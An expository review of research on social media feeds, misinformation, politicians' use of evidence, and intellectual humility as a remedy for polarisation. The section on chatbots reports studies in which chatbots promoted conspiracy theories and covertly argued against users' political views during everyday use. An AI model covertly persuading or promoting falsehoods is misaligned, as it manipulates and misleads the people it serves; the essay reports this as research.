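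Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested X's own algorithm instead of one they had designed. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users to spend seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one. About a quarter had previously used the chronological feed, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

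Switching it on moved people's opinions to the right. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable. Switching it off had no such effect. Neither change affected how much people disliked the other party.

| Change to the feed | Length | Feelings about the other party | Political opinions |
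|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first (Facebook and Instagram) | 3 months | No measurable change | No measurable change |
| A third fewer like-minded posts (Facebook) | 3 months | No measurable change | No measurable change |
| Algorithm switched on (X) | 7 weeks | No measurable change | Moved right |
| Algorithm switched off (X) | 7 weeks | No measurable change | No measurable change |
| Fewer hostile posts (X) | 1 week | About 2 degrees warmer | Not compared |

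The shift to the right came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, so it may have increased issue polarisation even though dislike stayed the same. The sample was too small to firmly establish this difference between the parties.

### Why the results differ

On X, Piccardi and colleagues cut exposure to hostile posts by 91 per cent. The Facebook experiment instead showed people fewer like-minded posts, which reduced uncivil content by only about a tenth, from 3.15 to 2.81 per cent of views. Like-minded posts include anything shared by people with the same politics, even holiday photographs, which are unlikely to make anyone hate the other party. This suggests that people's feelings towards the other party depend more on how hostile the posts are than on whether they come from their own side.

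Timing may also matter. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who switched to X's algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists. People already using that feed may have followed such activists years earlier, and would still see their posts after switching it off. That would explain why switching it off changed nothing on X, and perhaps why it changed nothing on Facebook and Instagram in 2020. However, people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

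The platforms differ too. People are more likely to go to X for politics than to other platforms, and its owner can change the algorithm at any time. X's 2023 algorithm showed users fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed did (11 per cent of posts instead of 27) and more from political activists. Another platform's algorithm, or X's own in a later year, may not have the same effects.

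None of these experiments can measure what years of social media have done to a country. Each compares people whose feeds changed with people whose feeds didn't, while both groups live among the same politicians, journalists and friends. If social media rewards politicians for insulting their opponents, and television broadcasts the insults, both groups hear them and the comparison misses the effect. Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether have the same limitation. In the best such studies, leaving Facebook reduced Americans' disagreement over issues but not their dislike of the other party, and in Bosnia and Herzegovina it lowered people's opinion of other groups.

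Average effects can also hide harm to a few people. Nyhan and colleagues looked for stronger effects in many subgroups, including people who had seen the most like-minded content, and found none. But a study of ordinary users may include very few of the people who watch extremist videos every night.

### Chatbots as political sources

Voters have also begun to ask chatbots about politics. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, tested three language models on party positions in the 2025 German and Dutch elections. The models did well when the evidence was clear, but often gave confident answers when it was vague or contradictory. They also toned down the parties' language, which could misinform voters but is unlikely to make them angrier. A company could do more harm by using its chatbot to persuade people. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively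 promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that chatbots could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it, though telling them to use only accurate information made them much less persuasive when they argued for a conspiracy. But a chatbot can only change people's minds about subjects they discuss with it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For some, it covertly argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the topic came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved support by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect, while one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. The policy never came up for four in ten of those given the covert version.

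### Cause or symptom?

Misinformation is probably not the main cause of polarisation. Most people see little of it, and the Facebook experiment reduced exposure further with no measurable effect on polarisation. People can also polarise without misinformation, as O'Connor and Weatherall's simulations of honest scientists show. Surveys that follow the same people over time suggest that dislike of the other party predicts which media they use later, rather than the other way round.

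Ginzburg (2025), in *Fact-Finding in Social Networks*, gives another reason to think that polarisation comes first. In his model, voters decide how much effort to put into finding out a fact, such as whether the government is competent, and share what they learn with their contacts. Suppose the government has a 50 per cent chance of being competent. A voter who supports it gets a payoff of 1 if it is competent and 0 if it is not, minus a personal penalty for supporting it at all. Voting against it gives her 0.

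A centrist whose cost is 0.5 expects to gain nothing from either vote if she doesn't know whether the government is competent. If she finds out, she can support it only when it is competent, which is worth 0.5 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.25. For an opponent whose cost is 0.9, the same knowledge is worth only 0.5 × (1 − 0.9), or 0.05, because he will probably vote against the government anyway. A strong supporter whose cost is 0.1 also gains only 0.05. Voters therefore have less reason to look for facts as they move towards the extremes, and the electorate becomes less informed.

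This is a version of rational ignorance, except that Ginzburg's voters care about making the right choice even if their vote won't decide the election. He hasn't tested the model on real voters, and it concerns missing knowledge rather than false belief. But someone who puts little effort into checking a claim is also less likely to find out it is false.

On this evidence, misinformation is mainly a symptom of polarisation, at least in the United States. The people who consume most of it usually held extreme views already, though it may well make some of them more extreme. There is better evidence that hostile posts on social media, which need not be false, contribute to polarisation, but their effect is modest. If the 2-degree improvement on X lasted, someone who rated the other side at 26 out of 100 would rate it at 28.

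## How politicians treat evidence and truth

Politicians' false claims often reach more people than fake news websites do. Fact-checkers can test such claims one at a time, but nobody can check a century of speeches that way. Researchers have instead used computers to measure how politicians justify what they say and the reliability of the websites they link to. A few have also run experiments on politicians.

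### Measuring appeals to evidence

The Evidence-Minus-Intuition (EMI) score measures how much more a speech appeals to evidence than to intuition. Aroyehun, Simchon and colleagues calculated it for 8.4 million speeches in the US Congress between 1879 and 2022 (*Computational analysis of US congressional speeches*, 2025).

The researchers started with a list of 49 evidence words, such as "fact", "proof" and "statistics", and a list of 35 intuition words, such as "believe", "guess" and "common sense". They then trained a program on the speeches to represent every word as 300 numbers, so that words used in similar ways have similar numbers. They averaged these numbers over each list to get a profile of evidence language and one of intuition language, and over each speech to get a profile of the speech. They measured how closely each speech matched the two language profiles, adjusted for its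 length, and expressed both results in standard deviations from the average speech. The EMI score is the evidence result minus the intuition result. A speech one standard deviation above average for evidence and half a standard deviation below average for intuition scores 1 − (−0.5), or 1.5. A score of zero means that the speech has the same balance of evidence and intuition as the average speech, which may not be an even balance.

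To check the score, 156 people rated 592 passages. Given one passage they judged evidence-based and one they judged intuition-based, the score ranks the two correctly 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It does much better on passages from the 1980s and 1990s (over 90 per cent) than on those from 2019 onwards (74 per cent, based on only 32 passages).

The score measures how speakers justify their claims, not whether the claims are true. A senator who reads out invented statistics will score well. The preprint of *Computational analysis of US congressional speeches* includes a tribute to a dead colleague among its low-scoring examples, though nobody would expect a tribute to contain data. The list of intuition words also includes "lie", "bogus" and "propaganda", so a member who correctly calls a claim bogus lowers her score. A low score also does not show what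 Cassam calls epistemic insouciance, since people who speak from conviction may care a great deal about the truth.

### Congress since the 1970s

Congress's average score rose from the 1940s, peaked in 1975–76 and has since fallen by about 0.03 per two-year session. In 2021–22 it was the lowest on record. The two parties' scores have mostly moved together (a correlation of 0.78), though in the last session the typical Republican speech scored −0.75 and the typical Democratic one −0.44. The trend looks much the same when every topic gets equal weight, so changes in what Congress debates don't fully explain it.

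Aroyehun and colleagues suggest several causes, including party leaders' control over who speaks. Another is live television, which reached the House in 1979 and the Senate in 1986 and gave members a reason to perform for viewers instead of persuading colleagues. The decline began before the cameras arrived, so television can't have started it but may have prolonged it.

As the score fell, the parties' voting records moved apart, income inequality rose and Congress passed fewer laws. Polarisation in one session helped predict the score in the next, but not the reverse. The score did help predict inequality two years later, even after the researchers controlled for earlier inequality and polarisation. But many other things changed steadily over the same decades, and any of them could have affected both the score and inequality.

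### Seven countries

In *Epistemic orientation in parliamentary discourse is associated with deliberative democracy*, Aroyehun, Lewandowsky and Garcia (2026) extended the method to 15 million passages from the parliaments of the United States, Italy, Iceland, Poland, Turkey, West Germany and reunified Germany. Three language models rated each passage for evidence and intuition, and the researchers combined these ratings with a similarity measure like the earlier one. The new score ranks the 592 American passages correctly 82.5 per cent of the time. Those passages are all in English, so the score's accuracy in Turkish or Polish is less certain.

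Aroyehun and colleagues compared each country's yearly score for evidence-based language in parliament with an index of deliberative democracy based on experts' ratings. The two were positively correlated in every country, from 0.36 in West Germany to 0.59 in Turkey. Higher language scores were also associated with higher democracy ratings a year later, and higher ratings with higher language scores a year later. They think the two may reinforce each other.

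There are reasons to be cautious about the link between the index and the score. They partly measure the same thing, because the experts who rate deliberative democracy consider, among other things, whether politicians give reasoned justifications. Both also change slowly, so last year's figure is a good guide to this year's. The models don't allow for this, so they provide little evidence about which came first. A government that is becoming more authoritarian might also lower both at once by bullying the opposition and no longer giving reasons.

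### The politician or the setting?

A parliament's low average score for evidence-based language could mean that voters have elected people who care little for evidence, or that ordinary politicians face pressure to talk that way. *Epistemic orientation predicts legislative effectiveness among members of the US Congress* (Aroyehun, Lewandowsky and Garcia, 2026) examines individual members. In both parties, those whose votes put them further from the political centre used less evidence-based language. Members with higher scores also got more of their bills further through Congress. That correlation is only 0.141, so the score accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in effectiveness, but it remained after controlling for seniority, committee posts, topics and how much each member spoke. Evidence may persuade colleagues, or members whose bills are advancing may have more occasion to explain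 them.

The researchers then compared what members said on the floor of Congress with what they posted on Twitter within the same three-month periods between 2013 and 2022. The scores correlated at 0.442, so members who relied more on evidence in one place tended to do so in the other. Members scored 0.15 lower on Twitter than on the floor.

Whether a member's party held power made a bigger difference than the platform. Members whose party was in the minority in their chamber scored 0.43 lower, and those whose party opposed the president scored 0.42 lower. In a separate analysis of floor speeches since 1973, committee chairs scored 0.37 higher than other members. Chairs have expert staff and bills to defend, while minority members can rarely pass anything and have more to gain from attacking. But parties may also choose chairs who already talk like experts.

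In the comparison with Twitter, the platform, date, party, chamber and opposition status together explained about 14 per cent of the variation in scores, and lasting differences between members explained another 36 per cent. The analysis of floor speeches since 1973 also took account of topics, committee posts and several other facts about members. In that analysis, the recorded factors explained 38 per cent of the variation and lasting differences only 24 per cent. Some of what looks like a politician's character may therefore be a lasting but unmeasured part of the setting, such as a safe district or a good speechwriter.

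### The Bundestag after 2017

In September 2017 the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) won its first seats in the federal parliament, the Bundestag. Saleth, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026), in *German parties shifted towards intuition-based rhetoric after the far right's parliamentary breakthrough*, analysed 59,170 Bundestag speeches and 4.5 million politicians' tweets from 2015 to 2025. They estimate that evidence-minus-intuition (EMI) scores in Bundestag speeches dropped by 0.427 at the 2017 election. This is about a third of the standard deviation among speeches and nearly three-quarters of the average gap between the AfD and the centre-right CDU/CSU. The estimate compares centre and left parties with their own earlier speeches, so the AfD's low scores can't explain the drop. Scores on Twitter declined only slightly and gradually.

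The drop remained when the researchers controlled for topic, so more talk about immigration in the Bundestag doesn't fully explain it. They suggest that established parties may have copied the newcomers' style. If so, the chamber's settled habits of debate, which Fricker would call part of its ethos, changed very quickly.

Other explanations are possible. Scores also fell at the elections of 2021, when the AfD lost votes, and 2025, when it gained many. The 2017 election also returned the liberal FDP to parliament after four years out, and raised the opposition's share of the seats from about a fifth to more than two-fifths. If opposition has the same effect in Germany as it seems to have in the United States, the larger opposition alone would have lowered the average. Saleth and colleagues found a similar drop on the left and in the centre, but their "centre" mixes governing and opposition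 parties, so this doesn't show whether being in opposition lowered the scores. The German score is also less precise. It ranks passages correctly 72 per cent of the time, and individual readers often disagreed about the same passage.

None of the four EMI studies shows causation, because researchers analysed speeches that politicians had chosen to make, in circumstances that nobody had assigned at random. Statistical controls can only remove the influence of things the researchers measured, such as topics or committee posts. Saleth and colleagues suggest using regional differences in the AfD's success. For example, researchers could compare state parliaments that the party only just entered with ones it only just missed.

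There is some experimental evidence that the way politicians talk affects how other people talk. *Different honesty conceptions align across US politicians' tweets and public replies* reports that people who reply to a politician's tweet tend to adopt its way of appealing to facts or beliefs, and that the same happened in a controlled experiment.

### Sincerity and unreliable sources

Many voters seem to judge a politician's honesty by whether he says what he thinks. In several polls during Donald Trump's first presidency, about 75 per cent of Republicans called him honest, although the *Washington Post* counted more than 30,000 false or misleading statements by him. *Tolerance for democratic norm violations increases when sincerity replaces accuracy* (2026) connects this with right-wing populism, whose supporters care more about whether a speaker is authentic than whether a particular claim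 is true.

In *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts*, Lasser, Aroyehun and colleagues (2023) call this kind of honesty "belief speaking" and contrast it with "fact speaking", which appeals to accurate information. They measured both in tweets by members of Congress from 2011 to 2022, using word lists much like those behind the EMI score. Belief speaking and fact speaking became more common in both parties, especially after the 2016 election.

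The researchers also checked the websites that members linked to against scores from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites from 0 to 100. When Republicans' belief speaking rose by 10 per cent, the sites they linked to scored 12.8 points lower. For Democrats there was no reliable difference. A 10 per cent rise in fact speaking was associated with scores 10.6 points higher for Republicans and 2.1 points higher for Democrats.

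The contrast between the parties may be less sharp than this suggests. According to the preprint of *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts*, belief speaking was associated with worse sources among Democrats too when a second set of reliability ratings was used. When Republicans spoke in terms of facts, their sources were nearly as good as Democrats', so it is unlikely that Republicans simply can't tell good sources from bad ones. The researchers favour the explanation that Republicans who want to attack Democrats find the harshest material on unreliable sites.

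The preprint found no sign that voters punish politicians for sharing poor sources. Trump's share of the 2020 vote was no lower in states whose Republican members of Congress shared worse sources. This is a weak test because it uses votes for Trump rather than votes for the members themselves.

### Which parties share misinformation?

Lasser, Aroyehun and colleagues (2022), in *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites*, compared politicians in three countries between 2016 and 2022. They counted a site as untrustworthy if NewsGuard scored it below 60.

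| Party | Share of links to untrustworthy sites |
|---|---|
| Republicans (US) | 3.86% |
| Democrats (US) | 0.43% |
| Conservatives (UK) | 0.25% |
| Labour (UK) | 0.05% |
| CDU/CSU (Germany) | 0.18% |
| SPD (Germany) | 0.03% |

In the United States, Britain and Germany, the main party of the right had a higher percentage of untrustworthy links among those it shared than its rival on the left. Both parties' figures were tiny in Britain and Germany, where even the conservatives' were lower than the American Democrats'. The gap widened only in the United States, where the Republican figure rose from 2.4 per cent in 2016–18 to 5.5 per cent in 2020–22, while the Democratic figure stayed at about 0.4 per cent. Germany's AfD had the highest figure of any party in the table, though it fell from 8.3 to 6.4 per cent.

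In *When Do Parties Lie?*, Törnberg and Chueri (2025) compared the reliability of the sources that 8,198 members of parliament shared on Twitter from 2017 to 2022. The members came from 177 parties in 26 countries, mostly Western democracies. Populism, the idea that a corrupt elite has betrayed a virtuous people, was associated with unreliable sources only when combined with a right-wing position, and a right-wing position had no such association by itself. Many scholars had blamed populism in general, but left-wing populists shared no worse sources than mainstream parties. Right-wing populists may have more use for alternative news sites because they count the mainstream media among their enemies, whereas left-wing populists mostly attack the rich.

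Törnberg and Chueri conclude that the main problem is radical-right populism. Radical-right parties did have the lowest average, but it wasn't significantly different from that of conservative parties. The study also can't show that anyone lied, despite its title, because nobody can know whether politicians believe what they share, as Törnberg and Chueri acknowledge.

Counting links also misses what politicians claim in their own words. Coan, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech*, came closer to measuring those claims by training a language model to recognise arguments against mainstream climate science. They found that these arguments became more common in congressional speeches between 1994 and 2023. A speech that makes such arguments can still get a high EMI score if it cites many charts.

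### Experiments on politicians

Politicians' public statements may be a poor guide to how they reason. Martin Baekgaard and colleagues tested their reasoning directly in *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), using survey experiments with 954 Danish politicians. The politicians judged which of two providers of a public service had better results. When they knew that one provider was public and the other private, they tended to misread the figures in favour of the type they already preferred. Politicians who received more evidence relied on their existing views even more, although the researchers had expected more evidence to correct the bias.

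Lior Sheffer and colleagues gave decision problems to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and compared their answers with those of other people (*Nonrepresentative Representatives*, 2018). The politicians were more inclined than the others to keep spending on a failing project because money had already gone into it, and to stay with a policy if the researchers presented it as the existing one. Both groups took different risks depending on whether a choice was worded in terms of gains or losses.

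Politicians don't seem to reason better than the people who elect them, despite their experience. The experiments don't show why. Stubborn people may be more likely to go into politics, or politicians may learn to be stubborn because opponents and journalists punish them for changing their minds.

A later Danish experiment by Julian Christensen and Donald Moynihan slightly favours the second explanation. They asked some participants to justify their judgements, and the politicians among them relied more on their prior attitudes and less on the information. Justifying a position to critics is a large part of a politician's job, so the request may have led them to defend their side instead of checking the figures. This is discouraging for reforms that require ministers to publish their reasons, as Williams proposed for the Home Office. Such a rule may still help outsiders spot bad reasons,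 even if it doesn't improve the minister's thinking.

### Selection or incentives?

Voters and parties need to choose better candidates if politicians mishandle evidence mainly because of who gets elected, but if the cause is mainly the incentives they face in office, new politicians will soon behave like the old ones.

Incentives are the better-supported explanation for what politicians say in public. Members of Congress talk differently on Twitter than on the floor, and those in opposition talk differently from those in power. In one field experiment, before the 2012 elections, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler sent letters to randomly chosen American state legislators, warning them that fact-checkers could damage their reputations. Fact-checkers and reporters were later less likely to question the accuracy of those legislators' statements than the statements of legislators who weren't warned.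 Few legislators in either group had their accuracy questioned, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the warning could only have changed what legislators expected to happen if they said something false, not who was in office.

Selection probably matters too. Members keep some of their style from one setting to another, and those at the ideological extremes use less evidence-based language even after researchers control for their posts and their party's position. Voters who want a combative politician may elect one, but those voters then give her a reason to stay combative. This makes selection and incentives hard to separate in a politician who has only ever represented one district.

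Parties differ most clearly in the sources they share. Republicans linked to untrustworthy sites about nine times as often as Democrats did, and radical-right parties in other countries also shared unusually poor sources. Differences in the use of evidence-based language are smaller and less consistent. Aroyehun and colleagues find almost no difference between Republicans and Democrats over the whole period since 1873 after adjusting for topic and opposition status, although Republicans have scored lower since 2013. In the Bundestag, the CDU/CSU and the SPD have almost identical average scores, far above the AfD's.

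Republican members shared more than twice as many untrustworthy links in 2020–22 as in 2016–18. Selection can't easily explain this increase unless the newcomers were very different from the people they replaced. Researchers could test this by following only the members who served throughout. They could also track the same members' scores as their party gains or loses a majority, which abruptly changes their incentives but not their character.

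## Would more virtuous citizens be less polarised?

Voters help create politicians' incentives, so a public that disliked insults would probably hear fewer of them. Lynch believes that intellectual humility is crucial to democracy, and many psychologists hope that humility would make party supporters less hostile to one another. If it does, humble people should already be less polarised, and teaching humility should make people warmer towards the other party.

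### Are humble people less hostile?

*How intellectual humility relates to political and religious polarization* (Bowes and Tasimi, 2025) found that intellectually humbler people were less hostile to both political and religious opponents. According to *Intellectual humility is linked to less political and religious polarization* (Dolan, 2025), the 473 participants were all Republicans or Democrats, and all Christians or atheists. The pattern was much the same in all four groups. Participants also chose easy or hard puzzles for an opponent to solve. Humbler people showed less hostility here too, so the link doesn't depend only on how people describe their feelings.

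Humble people might be less hostile simply because they hold weaker opinions, a possibility that *Is intellectual humility polarized too?* (Koetke and Schumann, 2024) raises. When Bowes and Tasimi controlled for the strength of people's beliefs, humility still explained a further 3 to 5 per cent of the variation in polarisation. But it did little to protect people with other traits linked to polarisation, such as a tendency to treat political questions as moral ones.

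Nadelhoffer, Graves and colleagues, in *Partisanship, Humility, and Epistemic Polarization*, expected a strong link between humility and polarisation but didn't find one. They measured animosity by asking people whether they agreed with statements such as "Members of the opposite party are lazier than my own". Among 275 American partisans, humility correlated with animosity at −0.20 but did not correlate with the gap between people's thermometer ratings of the two parties. In a second sample of 318, general humility was unrelated to either measure.

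Humility about particular issues predicted animosity more strongly. In the second sample, people who accepted that their views on politics, climate change and immigration might be wrong showed less animosity (a correlation of −0.46). However, someone who accepts that her view on immigration might be wrong may not hold a strong view, so this correlation may partly reflect weak conviction.

Nadelhoffer and colleagues also asked people how much they admired humility, as distinct from how humble they were. Those who admired it more were slightly more hostile to the other party (0.18). Both the most and the least hostile people admired humility, but the most hostile thought their opponents had little of it in politics, while the least hostile thought their opponents had plenty. The researchers compare this with tolerance, since people who value tolerance highly are rarely tolerant of the intolerant.

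This result needs to be replicated. The researchers tested six such combinations of traits and perceptions, two of which were statistically significant, and 71 per cent of the sample were Democrats. Some of the animosity statements were also about the other party's closed-mindedness, so we would expect people who think their opponents lack humility to score high. Still, the result suggests that praising humility in public could do harm if each side takes the praise as describing itself.

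### Teaching humility

Correlations can't show whether humility reduces hostility, so *Partisan, Humble Thyself* (Anson, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,049 Americans. Some received messages designed to make them less sure that they knew more about politics than other people. Those who received the messages judged the other party less harshly and were more willing to talk to its supporters. This is evidence that confidence affects hostility, but making people doubt themselves for a few minutes doesn't change their character.

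An online course called Perspectives, which is meant to have a more lasting effect, consists of five to eight half-hour lessons on topics such as moral psychology, listening and the mistakes people make about the other party. *The Online Educational Program 'Perspectives' Improves Affective Polarization* (Welker, Duong and colleagues, 2023) reports data on 35,209 users, most of them students. Among those who answered questions both before and after the course, affective polarisation fell by 0.47 standard deviations and humility rose by 0.26. The comparison group was small, so the researchers also ran two randomised trials.

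The larger trial had 775 students, whose classes were assigned to take the course immediately or later. Polarisation, as measured on the thermometer, fell by 0.67 standard deviations among students who took the course and by 0.07 among those still waiting. Humility rose by 0.17 in the first group and fell by 0.07 in the second. In the other trial, with 341 government finance officers, humility rose and was still higher eight weeks after the course, but polarisation did not differ reliably between the two groups.

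The sample sizes make these results look more solid than they are. So many students skipped surveys or failed checks that the thermometer comparison includes only 105 people. Two of the researchers work for the organisation that makes the course, and a third, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, co-founded that organisation.

Even if the course works, humility is probably not the main reason. Students who took the course gained about 0.24 standard deviations more in humility than those still waiting to take it. If a gain of one standard deviation lowers polarisation by 0.2, the most that Nadelhoffer and colleagues' first correlation would suggest, this extra humility would lower polarisation by about 0.05. The actual difference between the groups was 0.60. Among the course's many users, the correlation between humility and polarisation before they started was only −0.09. Something else in the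 lessons, perhaps correcting mistaken beliefs about opponents, must account for most of the difference.

### Correcting beliefs about opponents

Nadelhoffer and colleagues suggest telling partisans that liberals and conservatives are, on average, about equally humble. Alain Cohn and Qingyi Wang tried something similar with intelligence and trustworthiness, in an experiment that Frawley-Panyard (2026) describes in *Can Knowing the Truth Bring Us Closer Together*. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on tests of both, but each side thought its own members were about 20 per cent better. Seeing the real results shrank this perceived gap by more than 60 per cent, but people's feelings towards the two parties barely changed.

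Behaviour changed a little more. Before the correction, participants wanted to be paid about $1 more to chat for ten minutes with an opponent than with someone from their own party. Afterwards, the difference was about 30 per cent smaller. So people may become more willing to deal with opponents they still don't like.

Other researchers have corrected people's beliefs about how extreme their political opponents are. Markant and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance*, asked 483 partisans to guess how far the other party supported political violence and undemocratic practices. Most guesses were much too high. People who then saw the true average were less supportive of these practices themselves than people who saw no correction. Showing every individual answer as a dot worked at least as well, but showing the average with a bar for the middle 75 per cent of answers worked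 less well. But in an earlier experiment by the political scientist James Druckman, a correction stopped working when people were then reminded that polls are uncertain.

Jan Voelkel and colleagues published the largest comparison of such methods in 2024, a "megastudy" that tested 25 short treatments on about 32,000 Americans. Most of the treatments reduced animosity. The most effective showed likeable people with different politics or emphasised an identity that supporters of both parties share. Far fewer reduced support for undemocratic practices, and how well a treatment reduced animosity didn't predict how well it reduced that support. A programme that makes voters friendlier to the other side may therefore do nothing to stop them excusing a politician who ignores an election result.

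### Talking to the other side

Many reformers would rather bring opponents together than send them messages. In 2019, about 500 registered voters, invited at random, spent a long weekend in Texas for America in One Room. They read balanced briefing papers, discussed five issues in moderated small groups, and questioned experts and politicians. Democrats and Republicans left feeling much warmer towards each other. But the weekend combined information, good manners and shared meals, so we can't tell which of these mattered.

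In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 American partisans chose an issue, stated their view and discussed it with a chatbot for up to four exchanges. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to one of the two parties and had it either agree or disagree with the participant. Using a chatbot let them vary party and agreement separately, which is rarely possible in real conversations because people from the other party usually disagree.

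| Chatbot's party and position | Change in the gap between ratings of the two parties | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Other party, agreed | −5.3 points | Warmer towards the other party |
| Own party, disagreed | −3.1 points | Colder towards own party |
| Other party, disagreed | −3.0 points | Warmer towards the other party |

*Thermometer ratings, compared with those of people whose chatbot shared both their party and their view.*

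The effect of a disagreeing opponent disappeared when the researchers counted only people who had correctly identified the chatbot's position. They think surprise reduces polarisation, because someone who meets a Republican in favour of gun control learns that party and opinion don't always go together. Participants became less polarised while hardly changing their own opinions.

The comparison may overstate the treatments' effects, though. Everyone talked to a chatbot, so part of the difference could come from people who grew fonder of their own side because their chatbot agreed with everything they thought. The table also shows why a lower polarisation score isn't always an improvement. A Democrat who comes to like Democrats less and Republicans no more counts as less polarised, even though she has only become more disappointed in her own party.

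When 1,627 of the participants answered the questions again at least four weeks later, nearly all the effects had gone. The exception was that people who had talked to someone in their own party who disagreed with them still thought the party's supporters were further from their own view. People had also enjoyed the surprising conversations less than those with an ally who agreed with them, so few people are likely to seek them out.

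Kim and colleagues suspect that lasting change would take repeated conversations. The finance officers' eight-week gain fits this idea, since their course lasted two months, but the gain was in humility, not goodwill. What people hear about the other party after a short exercise can also weaken its effect.

More virtuous citizens would probably be a little less polarised, but humility explains only a small part of why some people are more hostile to their opponents than others. The experiments suggest that partisans' beliefs about their opponents are easier to change than character, and none of them shows that a change in character brings lasting goodwill towards the other side.

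### Does humility make people give up on politics?

Less hostility might also come with weaker conviction and less participation in politics. Hannon and Kidd (2024), in *Is Intellectual Humility Compatible with Political Conviction?*, accept that a humble person can hold strong convictions, but think humility often weakens conviction in practice. They cite *Hearing the Other Side*, in which the political scientist Diana Mutz reports that people with politically mixed acquaintances understand opposing views better and tolerate them more, but take less part in politics. Humble people do tend to have more politically mixed acquaintances, according to Dolan (2023), in *Political heterophily may serve as a pathway*.

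Mutz considers two explanations. People who hear both sides may become unsure what they think, or they may know what they think and keep quiet to avoid quarrelling with friends. She believes the wish to avoid quarrels matters more. If so, a woman with friends in both parties might stop canvassing even though her convictions haven't changed.

Hannon and Kidd also worry that humility could weaken citizens' political convictions. A humble person tries to be no more confident than her evidence allows, and few citizens have good enough evidence to be confident about how to reduce poverty or run a health service. The philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi adds that a typical American's views on abortion, gun control and the minimum wage all match one party's, although these questions have little to do with each other. It would be odd if one party were right about all of them, so someone who agrees with her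 party on everything should suspect that she got some of her opinions from it without good reason.

Joshi's argument counts most against opinions people adopted from their party. A nurse who has seen how a staffing rule affected her ward has her own grounds for an opinion about the rule, whatever her party's position.

Hannon and Kidd don't assume that low confidence is bad. They describe a kind of political quietism, which they find in conservative thinkers such as Edmund Burke and Michael Oakeshott. A quietist takes up few causes because she can't study them all properly, declines to debate topics she hasn't prepared, and distrusts sweeping reforms whose effects nobody understands. This ideal suits newspaper columnists better than people who need something to change soon. A tenant facing eviction, for example, can't put off having a view until she understands the housing market.

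Surveys give mixed answers about whether humble people are less committed to their political views. Hodge and colleagues (2021), in *Political humility*, found that among 311 people, those who were humbler about politics were less committed to their views. But Dolan (2025), in *People with strong political beliefs can still be intellectually humble, study finds*, reports research that found no meaningful connection between humility and the strength of people's political beliefs. Krumrei-Mancuso and Newman, in *Sociopolitical Intellectual Humility as a Predictor of Political Attitudes and Behavioral Intentions*, surveyed 852 Americans and found that humbler people were less likely to avoid political discussion. Dolan (2020), in *New psychology research highlights the positive role intellectual humility could play*, reports another study that found no link between humility and taking part in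 political activities.

Finding no link between humility and participation doesn't refute Mutz, because the effect she describes would be hard to detect in such surveys. If humility correlates at 0.2 with having politically mixed acquaintances, and having such acquaintances correlates at −0.2 with participation, the correlation between humility and participation by this route would be only −0.04. A survey of 1,000 people would usually miss a correlation that small. But it would also mean that humility reduces participation too little to worry about much.

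The setting in which people disagree may affect their political engagement more than the disagreement itself. About a year after America in One Room, participants were more engaged in politics than a comparison group. They had met their opponents as strangers in a moderated discussion, so nobody risked a friendship by speaking up.

### When only one side gives ground

Worsnip has set out a dilemma for people who respond well to disagreement. As *Zetetic Intransigence and Democratic Participation* explains it, they ought to moderate their views when many others disagree. But if the other side doesn't do the same, policy will move towards it because of that side's stubbornness, which seems unfair.

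Suppose one party wants to spend £10 billion on childcare, an equally strong party wants to spend nothing, and they settle on £5 billion. If each moves its demand £2.5 billion towards the other's, they still settle on £5 billion. If only the first party moves, the demands are £7.5 billion and nothing, and the compromise falls to £3.75 billion. Careful inquiry can also disadvantage the side that practises it. If a tenth of one party's supporters in an evenly divided town stay at home on election day because they are still studying the issues, the other party wins.

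One reply is that the other side is so unreliable that its disagreement is no evidence of anything. That would rarely be true on every subject, and *Zetetic Intransigence and Democratic Participation* points out that the problem arises even if one's opponents are systematically wrong in every area but one.

A better reply separates what people believe from how they vote and bargain. A voter whose confidence in the childcare plan drops from 90 to 60 per cent still has reason to vote for it. Her party can admit privately that £10 billion may be too much but still refuse to lower its demand until the other party raises its own. Part of the problem remains, because voters who are only 60 per cent sure will probably campaign less hard than those who are certain, and a party that bargains tactically may find it harder to discuss the evidence openly. But if moderating brings someone's view closer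 to the truth, a policy that moves the same way may be better, even if the other side did nothing to deserve it.

### Accusing opponents of vice

Citizens can accuse their opponents of arrogance or dogmatism instead of becoming humbler themselves. Kidd calls this vice-charging, and in *Vice Charging* (Kidd, 2016) he defends it as legitimate criticism but thinks people do it carelessly. A fair critic should define the vice in terms the accused could accept and make clear whether she is accusing a person, a group or an institution.

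The argument over climate change shows how hard it is for political opponents to agree on who has an intellectual vice. A British environment minister called climate change deniers "dogmatic and blinkered", while the Republican senator Jim Inhofe called scientists who claimed to predict the climate arrogant. If the minister defines dogmatism as refusing to accept the authority of science, Inhofe is dogmatic by definition, but he will reject the charge because he disputes that authority.

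Kidd's *Charging Others With Epistemic Vice* (2016) identifies two deeper obstacles. Most people don't grow up in conditions that would teach them to think responsibly, which makes it harder to hold them responsible for their vices. The disputes that provoke charges of vice are also the ones in which critics and their targets are least likely to agree on what counts as a vice.

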